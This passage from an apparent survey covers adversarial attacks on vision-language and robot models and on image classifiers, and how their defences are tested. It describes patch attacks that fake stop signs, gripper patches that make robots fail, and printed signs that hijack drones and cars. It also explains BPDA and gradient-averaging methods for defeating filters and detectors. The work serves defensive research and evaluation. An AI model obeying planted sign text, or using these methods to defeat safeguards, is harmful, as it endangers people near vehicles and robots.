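Vulnerability also varies widely between models. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks succeeded only about 2% of the time on the open model Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget tested, but at least 26% of the time on FastVLM. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models, although its attack altered text as well as images. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer works less well to commercial models than between open ones. Its attack outperformed older methods on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 when every method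 used several surrogates and varied inputs.

### A false stop sign in driving scenes

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) applied feature matching to driving in *PhysPatch*, changing only about 1% of the image. They wanted the model to report a stop sign that wasn't there, which could make a car brake in traffic. The attack is black-box and computes the patch on three CLIP encoders. GPT-4o first picks a plausible surface in the scene for the patch, and the optimisation then adjusts the patch's shape and content.

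The researchers used 992 street photographs from the nuScenes driving dataset. They asked each model to describe the object most likely to affect the car's next decision, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer matched the target. DAPatch, in the table, is an older patch attack.

| Model | DAPatch | M-Attack, confined to a patch | PhysPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9% | 29.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
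| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.5% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| o3 | 0.3% | 13.5% | 17.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.6% | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% | 12.3% |

M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was over 90% when it could change the whole image, but 29.4% here, where it could change only 1% of the pixels. The tasks differ, but this restriction probably explains much of the drop. PAD, a defence designed for patches, reduced PhysPatch's success rate on GPT-4o to 16.8%.

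All these figures come from digital images, and the patch looks hard to print. To keep it inconspicuous, Guo and colleagues let it differ from the original surface by at most 16 steps out of 255. Biton and colleagues found much larger differences between two photographs of an unchanged scene. Guo and colleagues also tried the attack in ten real road scenes, but they show one success and give no success rate. They left out models built for driving, so the table covers only general-purpose models answering a driving question.

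### A patch on the robot's gripper

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) attacked two such models, π0 and its successor π0.5. In an earlier benchmark, π0 was notably resistant to simple adversarial changes.

Both models produce movements by flow matching. They start with random noise A and turn it into a short sequence of movements in ten steps:

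A ← A + v(A, o) / 10

Here o is everything the robot observes, and the network computes v, the direction of the next step. DRIFT uses PGD to find a patch that changes v at the first step as much as possible. The error then carries through the other nine steps.

The white-box attack uses a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, which covers about 2% of the wrist camera's image and sits over the gripper at the bottom. With this single patch, π0 failed 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise complete, compared with 3.7% for a patch of random colours. π0.5 needed a patch with four times the area, which caused failure in 99.3% of tasks. The robot typically closed its gripper after about four control steps instead of 46, then moved around without reaching the object.

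Attacking more steps made the patch weaker. When Tae and Lee attacked the first three steps together, the failure rate fell to 77.5%. They attribute this to gradients that point in conflicting directions and partly cancel. But for three steps they measured a loss of only about 6% of the gradient, which seems too little to explain the whole drop. A method that removes the conflicts did restore the failure rate to 100% for three and five steps.

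Tae and Lee ran every test in LIBERO, a robot simulator, and pasted the patch into the same place in every frame. A real sticker on the gripper would move with the wrist camera, so its size and angle in the image would change much less than a road sign patch's would. It would still have to work after being printed and under changing light, which they didn't test.

The patch also depends heavily on the model. A large patch made for π0 caused failure in 8.9% of π0.5's tasks, barely more than the 6.5% for random colours, while one made for π0.5 caused failure in 24.7% of π0's tasks. An attacker would therefore need the weights of the robot's own model, or a better way to make patches that transfer between models. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) proposes a physical patch meant to work on robot models that generate movements in different ways. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes natural-looking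 patches that steer a robot towards a chosen action, including a black-box version that needs only the robot's predicted movements.

Compressing the camera image as a medium-quality JPEG reduced DRIFT's success rate to 2%. When Tae and Lee included the compression in the optimisation, the success rate rose to 28.7%.

### Signs that the model reads

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) gives the model readable commands by placing a sign such as "PROCEED ONWARD" in the camera's view. The attack is black-box, but the attacker can query the model and knows its task and the developer's instructions to it. A language model suggests wordings, and a search then tries combinations of wording and colour on several images, keeping those that most often produce the desired answer.

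The tests covered GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, an open model, on three tasks. In the first, a drone chose a roof for an emergency landing, and the sign was on the crowded roof. In the second, a drone using the tracking system CloudTrack looked for a police car, and the sign was on a civilian car. The third used DriveLM, a driving system that asks the model a series of questions about the scene. The first three rows of the table show results for signs digitally inserted into images that the search had not used. The last two rows show results for a printed sign photographed by a small robot car facing an obstacle.

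| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Printed sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Printed sign at the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

Each figure is the share of answers that matched the attacker's goal. InternVL often gave that answer even when no sign was present, so much of its success rate was not due to the sign. In a further simulation, where the drone flew and landed by itself, a sign reading "Safe to land" diverted it to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs.

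In this attack, the model reads the sign correctly and treats it as an instruction, whereas a gradient-made pattern works because the encoder misrepresents the image. In the robot test, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, then gave the sign as a reason to proceed. Burbano and colleagues attribute the attack's better results on GPT-4o to the model's superior text recognition, which would mean that models that read text better are easier to attack this way.

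The sign's wording matters more than its appearance. In the landing task, well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 25.5% of the time on GPT-4o, while poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time. Combining well-chosen words with optimised colours raised the success rate to 72.8%. Adjusting the sign with InternVL's gradients brought essentially no improvement.

Burbano and colleagues also made an ordinary adversarial patch for the landing task, with full access to a third model, LLaVA-v1.6. The patch succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image and 40% when it covered 64%. They conclude that patches are impractical here, but they tested only one patch method, and DRIFT's results show how much the choice of loss can matter. They also tested the patch on a model they didn't use for the signs.

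Attacks on text prompts in general, where hostile wording overrides a developer's instructions, also remain an unsolved problem, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*.

### Robust encoders and longer reasoning

Attacks on pixels enter through the image encoder, so a developer can train the encoder on adversarial images. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of the open model LLaVA-v1.5. The original has an ordinary encoder. FARE has an encoder fine-tuned on attacks with ε = 2/255. Delta2 had adversarial training at ε = 8/255, both for the encoder and when the whole model learned to follow instructions about images.

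In white-box tests at ε = 16/255, PGD took an average of 5.7 steps to force a chosen wrong answer from the original model and 18.8 steps to force one from FARE. It did not succeed against Delta2 in 100 steps. At ε = 64/255 it succeeded against all three, taking an average of 25.4 steps for Delta2. One successful attack, which aimed to make Delta2 call a football a cube, visibly changed the ball into a box-like shape. The tests covered only four images, with three questions about each.

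McDonald and colleagues mainly tested whether extra computation at answer time also helps. Zaremba and colleagues had earlier found that longer reasoning made language models more resistant to many text attacks, but helped little with images. On Attack-Bard, a set of 200 images altered at 16/255 so that the attack would transfer to commercial models, longer reasoning reduced the attack success rate against the reasoning model o1-v only from 46% to 39%. McDonald and colleagues gave the three LLaVA models the same images with 30 possible answers, and had them answer either directly or after step-by-step reasoning.

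| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The robust encoders account for most of the improvement on attacked images, but they score about eight points lower on clean ones. Reasoning then added 9.5 points for FARE and 11 for Delta2, compared with 6.5 for the original. McDonald and colleagues conclude that extra computation helps mainly when the model is already robust. The table gives this only modest support, because the 3-point difference between FARE's gain and the original's is just six images. They call the original's gain non-significant at a strict threshold of 0.01, but it would be significant at the more common 0.05.

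They found the same pattern in a larger reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, which benefited significantly from thousands of tokens of reasoning only after they had made its encoder robust. Results on commercial models also suggest that reasoning alone gives little protection. Extended thinking lowered PhysPatch's success on Claude Sonnet 4 by only about two points. In tests of M-Attack's successor, o3 sometimes zoomed in on a suspicious area and described it as "glitchy", but its final answer stayed close to the attacker's target.

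McDonald and colleagues also increased computation by repeating part of the prompt. Five repetitions raised the number of PGD steps needed against Delta2 at 64/255 from 25.4 to 63.2, but an attacker who can run 25 steps can usually run 63. A real system also couldn't set this up for an unknown scene, because the repeated sentence correctly described the object and they instructed the model to trust it over the image.

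Robust encoders offer no obvious protection against a readable sign, because the encoder is processing the sign correctly. In a test that combined written text with a PGD attack, telling the model to ignore text in images made Delta2 harder to attack but didn't help the original LLaVA. A car can't ignore all text, however, because it has to obey road signs and the boards that road workers hold up. Burbano and colleagues argue that the model must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to the surroundings and the task.

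## Defences that filter or detect the input, and how they are tested

JPEG compression stopped Tae and Lee's robot patch almost completely, but the patch regained some of its effect once they included the compression in the optimisation. Many other defences that don't change the model's weights also stop attacks that ignore them, but lose some or all of their effect against an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence.

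### Filters, detectors and unusual layers

One kind of defence transforms the input before the model classifies it. The owner may compress the image, blur it, round its colours or redraw it with a generative model, hoping to erase the attacker's change and keep the content. Suppose a filter rounds every pixel value to the nearest ten. Values of 123 and 124 both become 120, so the slope at 123 is zero and PGD has no direction in which to move the pixel. But the weakness remains, because raising the pixel from 123 to 126 changes the filter's output from 120 to 130, turning a change of 3 into a change of 10.

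A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and rejects inputs that look adversarial. It usually computes a suspicion score and compares it with a threshold. The decision to accept or reject jumps at the threshold and is flat on either side, so an attacker who uses only that decision has no gradient to follow.

Detectors can also raise far more false alarms than correct ones when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 images in a million are adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly rejecting 5% of clean images. It then raises 95 correct alarms and almost 50,000 false ones.

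Other defences add randomness or unusual layers to the model itself. A classifier might resize each image by a random amount before processing it, so the gradient from one run describes a slightly different model from the one that handles the next query. A k-Winners-Take-All layer keeps only its k largest activations and sets the others to zero. A small change to the image can alter which activations are kept and make the output jump, but the gradient doesn't capture these jumps. Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner defeated, masked the gradient by making the model's scores very large.

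### Getting round a masked gradient

For a step without a useful slope, attackers use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Write g for the filter and f for the classifier behind it. The attacker runs the real filter forwards, so the loss is that of the complete system, but replaces g with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. A filter should leave clean images almost unchanged, so the simplest stand-in is one that changes nothing:

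∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x)

Suppose the classifier's loss rises when the rounding filter passes it a brighter pixel. BPDA then gives a positive slope at a pixel value of 123. Two steps of size 2 raise the pixel to 127, and the filter's output jumps to 130. The approximate gradient can be crude, as long as it points in the right direction often enough. If a filter changes the image a lot, the attacker can train a smooth network to imitate it and use that network's gradient.

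If a defence adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, as patch designers do over many views with EOT. If the useful part of a slope is 1 and the random part has a standard deviation of 5, a single run often gives the wrong sign. Averaging 100 independent runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, so the sign is usually right, but each attack step then requires 100 gradient calculations instead of one.

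To get past a detector, the attacker has to fool it and the classifier with the same image. If s is the suspicion score and t the threshold, one way is to maximise

L(x + δ, y) − λ · max(0, s(x + δ) − t)

where λ sets the weight of avoiding detection. The second term is zero once the detector would accept the image, so the attack then concentrates on the classifier. Using the score in place of the final decision restores the slope. A test in which the attacker maximises only L shows how the detector performs against someone who doesn't know it is there.

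### Published defences that failed

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced BPDA in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found masked gradients in seven, of which they broke six completely and one partly. Later papers differ slightly on the number broken. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review with a testing toolkit, reports seven, while *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports eight.

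After this, more researchers tested their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often not thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues studied thirteen such defences and broke them all. A defence's designer has little reason to keep attacking it after the first few attempts fail.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. This total doesn't give a failure rate, because researchers choose which defences to attack and may prefer those that look weak. It also leaves out many bad defences, because breaking a single defence rarely counts as a research contribution. Attack papers therefore tend to present several breaks together, and some defences may remain unbroken only because nobody has tried to break them.

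### AutoAttack and RobustBench's entry rules

Designing an attack for every defence takes time and skill, so Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a standard test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in sequence:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
2. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that makes the model return a chosen wrong class.
4. Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores.

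Each attack runs only on images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since another attack could lower it but never raise it. Talluri reports that Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

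*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack, and its main table for CIFAR-10 uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. To enter, a classifier must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time it processes the same image, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude certain filters, all randomised defences, and defences that search for a cleaned-up image each time.

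The leaderboard has these rules for practical reasons. When gradients are zero, testers need BPDA or a similar method, which they have to adapt to each defence. Averaging over randomness often works but isn't always enough, and computing gradients through an optimisation loop is difficult or takes a great deal of computation. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard, because randomness can improve robustness, and say they will relax them if a reliable standard test appears.

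AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even within the rules, so the software flags results that may be unreliable, and the leaderboard separately lists the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. Talluri reports that the Margin Decomposition attack, which counters a different kind of gradient masking, beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Talluri also cites work showing that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some settings.

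### Gains that disappeared on the leaderboard

A standard attack is enough to defeat some defences. On the RobustBench leaderboard, as of April 2026, ClusTR has a clean accuracy of 91.03% but a robust accuracy of 0.00%, no better than an undefended network. k-Winners-Take-All had a robust accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack, which flagged the result as potentially unreliable. One run of Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack then lowered it to 7.40%. A separate adaptive evaluation reduced another k-Winners-Take-All network to 0.16%, even though it had also been adversarially trained.

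MeanSparse is a harder case because it is added to classifiers that are already robust. It replaces activations close to their average with that average. If a feature averages 2.0 and the cut-off is 0.3, every value between 1.7 and 2.3 becomes 2.0, so changes within that range have no effect and the gradient there is zero. BPDA restores the gradient by treating the layer as if it left its input unchanged.

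Stable Neural ODE also adds to an existing network, inserting a block that follows a differential equation towards a stable point. Testers attacked it with adversarial examples computed on the original network. The leaderboard lists the original networks too, so readers can see what each addition contributed.

| Addition and original network | Original network, robust accuracy | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, lowest known |
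|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable Neural ODE on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All three additions appear to help under AutoAttack, by 1.0 to 4.7 percentage points, but under the stronger attacks all three networks do slightly worse than the originals. The additions therefore had no measurable benefit, and almost all the robustness came from the training of the original networks. AutoAttack flagged the Stable Neural ODE result but neither MeanSparse result, so a small gain may not be real even when AutoAttack doesn't flag it.

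### Diffusion purification and Ensemble Everything Everywhere

RobustBench's rule against randomness excludes diffusion purification, one of the most promising filters of recent years. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. To purify an image, the defender adds enough random noise to mask the adversarial change, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. This should produce a clean image with the same content, which an ordinary classifier can label correctly.

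Early evaluations reported substantial robustness, but they had two faults. The attacker needs a gradient through the whole chain of denoising steps, which takes a great deal of memory, and testers used approximations or made errors in computing it. They also often judged an image after purifying it only once. Suppose an adversarial image survives purification 10% of the time. A single trial will usually count it as defended, but an attacker who submits it 20 times has a chance of

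1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

of succeeding at least once.

A defender can counter repeated attempts by purifying several copies of the input and taking a majority vote. This works well if each copy has only a 10% chance of failing. But if the attacker can make most copies fail in the same way, the vote makes the wrong answer more certain. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues computed the gradient correctly in 2025, sampled the randomness properly, and found that the robustness collapsed even with majority voting. A second group, which built a testing framework called DiffHammer, independently reached the same conclusion. Talluri recommends judging randomised defences on at least 50 draws. The results cover only images, so purification of audio and text still needs the same scrutiny.

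Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024, combines predictions from several layers of a network and processes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. It did well against standard attacks, and the changes that attackers computed against it looked to people like the target class, which suggested that its gradients were meaningful. Within months, a group that included Carlini and Tramèr showed that the randomness and the method of combining predictions masked the gradient. Their adaptive attack removed most of the reported robustness.

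### AI agents that break defences

If software could design adaptive attacks, researchers could test far more defences. AutoAdvExBench measures how well AI agents do this. An agent receives a paper describing a defence and the defence's code, and must produce adversarial images that defeat the defence. The score is easy to check because the benchmark only has to run the defended classifier on the images.

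Carlini, Rando and colleagues started from 612,495 papers and narrowed them to 211 distinct defences with public code. They could run the code for only 46 of these papers, which gave them 51 implementations. The others failed mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. They added 24 cleaner versions of known defences from a self-study course, comparable to the practice puzzles security students solve.

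The 2025 conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues has the newest scores:

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models are almost equal on the exercises, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many defences in real research code. Understanding untidy code is evidently a large part of breaking these defences. The best combination broke about 19 of the 51 research implementations. These scores date from mid-2025, and newer models would probably do better.

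The scores are a better measure of the agents than of the defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues warn that they may have chosen poor settings for some defences or used simplified versions, so a successful attack doesn't prove that the original defence fails. Some of the defences already had published attacks that the models could have seen in training. Having seen them probably helped little, since giving an early agent the attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate.

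### Three defences from 2026

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with reinforcement learning. During training, the classifier picks a label partly at random and gets a reward if the label is correct. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy under PGD from 5% to 56% and lowered accuracy on clean images by about two points. The attack had a very large ℓ2 budget of 7.0, enough to change every colour value in the image by 32 on a scale of 0 to 255.

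Zou and colleagues also measured the gradients. With ordinary training, successive PGD gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. With reward training the similarity was about −0.2, so successive steps tended to undo one another. The gradients were also much smaller. These measurements explain why PGD fails, but they don't show that reward training removed any adversarial examples. The researchers therefore also tested the defence with AutoAttack and with adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary classifier. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

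| Training | PGD | AutoAttack | Transfer from ordinary classifier | Transfer from adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.0% | 11.6% | – | 7.2% |
| Reward | 55.8% | 12.0% | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| Ordinary, adversarial | 5.0% | 19.6% | 9.5% | – |
| Reward, adversarial | 48.6% | 32.4% | 30.9% | 22.6% |

Reward training alone fails both added tests, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend combining it with adversarial training, and the combination beats adversarial training alone in every column. But the combination's gradients still appear to be masked. A white-box attack should be at least as strong as a transfer attack, yet examples transferred from an adversarially trained classifier reduce its accuracy to 22.6%, while PGD run directly on it only reduces accuracy to 48.6%. None of the attacks in the study averages the gradient over nearby points, an obvious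 way to deal with unstable directions. The AutoAttack figure of 32.4% may therefore be too high.

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs no access to the classifier it protects. It uses CLIP to measure how well an image matches each of ten phrases, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", and combines the ten similarities into one score, using weights derived from 200 clean images. Krakover and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that an attacked image gets a higher score than a clean one, and is 50% for a detector that guesses.

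Across four classifiers, the CLIP detector averaged between 85% and 93% over seven attacks. With a Wide ResNet, it scored above 99% on FGSM and PGD at 8/255, but only 78% on DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, it scored about 63% on those two. Krakover and colleagues found that these two attacks change mainly the edges of objects, so the result looks less like noise. Both also search for the smallest change that works, which leaves less for a detector to find. Measuring the noise in the image did as well as the CLIP detector on FGSM for the Wide ResNet, so high scores at 8/255 are not very hard to reach.

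All seven attacks target the classifier alone. An adaptive attacker could download CLIP, use the published phrases, and estimate the weights from similar clean images. Every step from the pixels to the detector's score is differentiable, so the attacker could add the score to the loss without BPDA. Attacks on vision-language models already alter images to control the features that CLIP encoders compute. Until someone tests an attack on both the classifier and the detector, the published figures apply only to attackers who are unaware of the detector.

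Kaul and colleagues did run adaptive attacks on their detector. The detector rounds each pixel value to a neighbouring prime number, and a secret bit for each pixel determines whether it rounds up or down. With two decimal places, for example, 0.38 becomes either 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then compares the image's nearest neighbours after rounding with those in a network's feature space. An adversarial change should give the image new neighbours in the feature space but have less effect on the rounded version.

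The detector told clean images from attacked ones with 97.9% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. When the attacker also tried to make the two neighbourhoods agree, accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% on three datasets. That is roughly five to eight times as many errors, but still much better than guessing. The attacker knew the architecture but not the secret bits. This assumption is reasonable if the owner treats the bits like a cryptographic key and can replace them after a leak, but the result doesn't cover an attacker who has obtained them.

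The paper's title calls the detection provable, but the proof guarantees a difference between the two spaces only if the attacked image's neighbours in the feature space split into a near group and a far group with a wide enough gap between them. If an attacker gets a wrong answer without creating that gap, the guaranteed difference is zero. The measured 84% to 90% is therefore better evidence of what the detector can do than the theorem is.

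### Signs of an unreliable claim

Readers can often spot a doubtful robustness figure from the published results, without running an attack of their own. These are the most useful signs:

- A transfer or query attack lowers accuracy more than a white-box attack with the same budget. The white-box attack is then failing to use what the attacker knows.
- One gradient step does more damage than many. PGD should do at least as well as FGSM, so the gradient is probably misleading it.
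- Accuracy stays high with an enormous budget. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so accuracy on ten equally common classes can't truly exceed 10%.
- Accuracy is still falling when the test stops. More steps, restarts or random draws would probably lower it further.
- The attacker ignores part of the system, such as a filter or a detector.
- A defence added to a robust network gains a few points under AutoAttack, but nobody has tried BPDA or transferred adversarial examples from the original network.

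Passing all these checks doesn't prove a defence works, because an attack nobody has thought of may still succeed. If testers report how hard they tried to break the defence, which attacks failed and why, the next attacker can build on their work.

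## Adversarial training step by step

The networks to which researchers added MeanSparse and Stable Neural ODE owed almost all their robustness to adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples computed against its own current weights. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry and colleagues instead set the goal

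min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over images x with labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the developer's. If even the largest loss within the budget is small for some image, no attack within that budget can make the network misclassify it.

### One training step

Each training step works as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
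2. Run PGD on each image from a random start, keeping the weights fixed. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the 0-to-255 scale.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a little way downhill and discard the attacked images.

Each training update changes the weights slightly, so the next batch needs a new attack. One PGD run per image is enough, because the same image is used again later in training, with a new random start.

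The third step treats the attack as fixed, although changing the weights also changes the attacker's best choice of δ. The one-pixel example from the discussion of PGD, where a change of δ altered the loss by 6δ − δ², shows why this works. Suppose the 6 is twice a weight θ = 3, so the loss changes by 2θδ − δ². The attacker's best choice is then δ = θ = 3, which raises the loss by 9. Once training lowers θ to 2.9, an attacker who stays at δ = 3 raises the loss by 8.40, and one who adjusts to δ = 2.9 raises it by 8.41. The adjustment matters very little because the loss is flat at its peak, and it matters even less for smaller changes in θ. Under Danskin's theorem, a general result from optimisation, the gradient computed at the worst-case δ is also the gradient of the worst-case loss, provided there is only one worst-case δ.

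The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but real networks have kinks where a unit switches on or off, and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands on a kink, and that the update still lowers the loss at the adversarial example PGD found. In their experiments, the loss on attacked images fell steadily. But the update doesn't address stronger attacks that the inner search missed, so a weak inner search can make the training fail.

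The inner search also accounts for most of the cost. Count one forward pass through the network as 1 unit. Computing the gradient for the weights takes about 2 more, so an ordinary training step costs 3. An attack step needs a forward pass and a gradient for the image only, which together cost about 2. Ten attack steps therefore multiply the cost by

(10 × 2 + 3) / 3 ≈ 7.7

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) give a factor of nine for their own training, which uses a loss that takes more compute.

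Robustness also requires a larger network, because the decision boundary has to stay some distance from every training image. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from clean images. On CIFAR-10, making the network's layers ten times wider raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%.

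### TRADES and weight perturbation

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two kinds. Some images are wrong even without an attack. The others are right but lie so close to the decision boundary that an attacker can push them across it. Their method, TRADES, gives each kind its own term:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

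Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The first term penalises wrong answers on clean images. The second penalises changes in the network's output when the image is perturbed, whether or not the answer is correct. β sets the weight of the second term.

Suppose a network gives a cat photograph a 90% probability of being a cat and 10% of being a dog, and an attack changes these to 60% and 40%. Standard adversarial training uses only the loss on the attacked image, which is 0.51. TRADES uses the loss on the clean image, 0.11, plus β times the divergence between the two predictions, 0.23. With β = 6, a common setting, the total is about 1.5, most of which comes from the divergence term.

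The attack inside TRADES maximises the divergence. Both the divergence and its gradient are zero at the clean image, so the attack first adds a tiny amount of random noise. The stability term doesn't use the label, so unlabelled images can contribute to it.

On one CIFAR-10 network, raising β from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD from 44.7% to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy. On a larger network with β = 6, TRADES reached 56.61% under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network in the same test.

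Adversarial weight perturbation, introduced in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), attacks the weights as well as the images:

min over θ of max over v of E[ max over δ of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

where v is a change to the weights, limited to a small fraction of their size. After attacking the images, the method moves the weights slightly uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, which tend to do better on new images.

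On RobustBench, a network trained with weight perturbation has a robust accuracy of 56.17%, about three points more than the same architecture trained with TRADES. The gain is much smaller for networks also trained on extra photographs. The best-known of these has a robust accuracy of 59.53%, compared with 60.04% for one of the same size trained with weight perturbation.

### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

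The simplest way to reduce the computation is to replace PGD with a single FGSM step, but early attempts failed. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network this way, and it correctly classified 90.3% of clean images and 95.1% of FGSM images, but 0.0% of PGD images.

Wong, Rice and Kolter found in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that a random start could prevent the failure. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

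| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

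When Wong and colleagues gave PGD training the same modern speed-ups as single-step training, it did 4.6 points better than their best single-step network but took about six times as long. Their conclusion that single-step training is as effective as PGD training is true if the comparison is with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published.

Adversarial training with single-step FGSM can fail suddenly, a problem known as catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD can fall to zero within one pass through the training data, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. The network has learned to make FGSM's single step ineffective, which is a form of unintended gradient masking.

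Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it makes the training attacks more varied. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the benefit to smaller changes, for which the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate. With a random start and a step of 8/255, half the pixel values reach the edge of the budget and the rest stop inside it, so the average change is 6/255. A step of 10/255 raises the average to about 6.9/255. A step of 16/255 takes every value to the edge, and in the table that run lost all its robustness. The result fits both explanations, because a step of that size also removes the variety. But the same paper shows that a random start no longer prevents the failure when ε is larger, so variety alone is not enough to prevent it.

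*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a third account and argues that successful runs also overfit but recover. The test of this removed the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed several times and still ended up robust, which shows that the random start isn't essential if training can recover some other way.

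In the doctoral thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) followed one collapse at ε = 16/255, in the ninth pass through the data. He linked it to "abnormal" training examples, for which the attack step fails to mislead the network, and found that suppressing them prevented the collapse. He also found that the collapsing network relies on shortcuts that only look robust, and he used weight perturbation to disrupt them.

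Another remedy, GradAlign, penalises a network if its gradients at neighbouring points differ, so that one step remains a good guide to the whole budget. According to *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), such remedies can take as long as multi-step training, which cancels the time saved by using a single step.

### Robust overfitting

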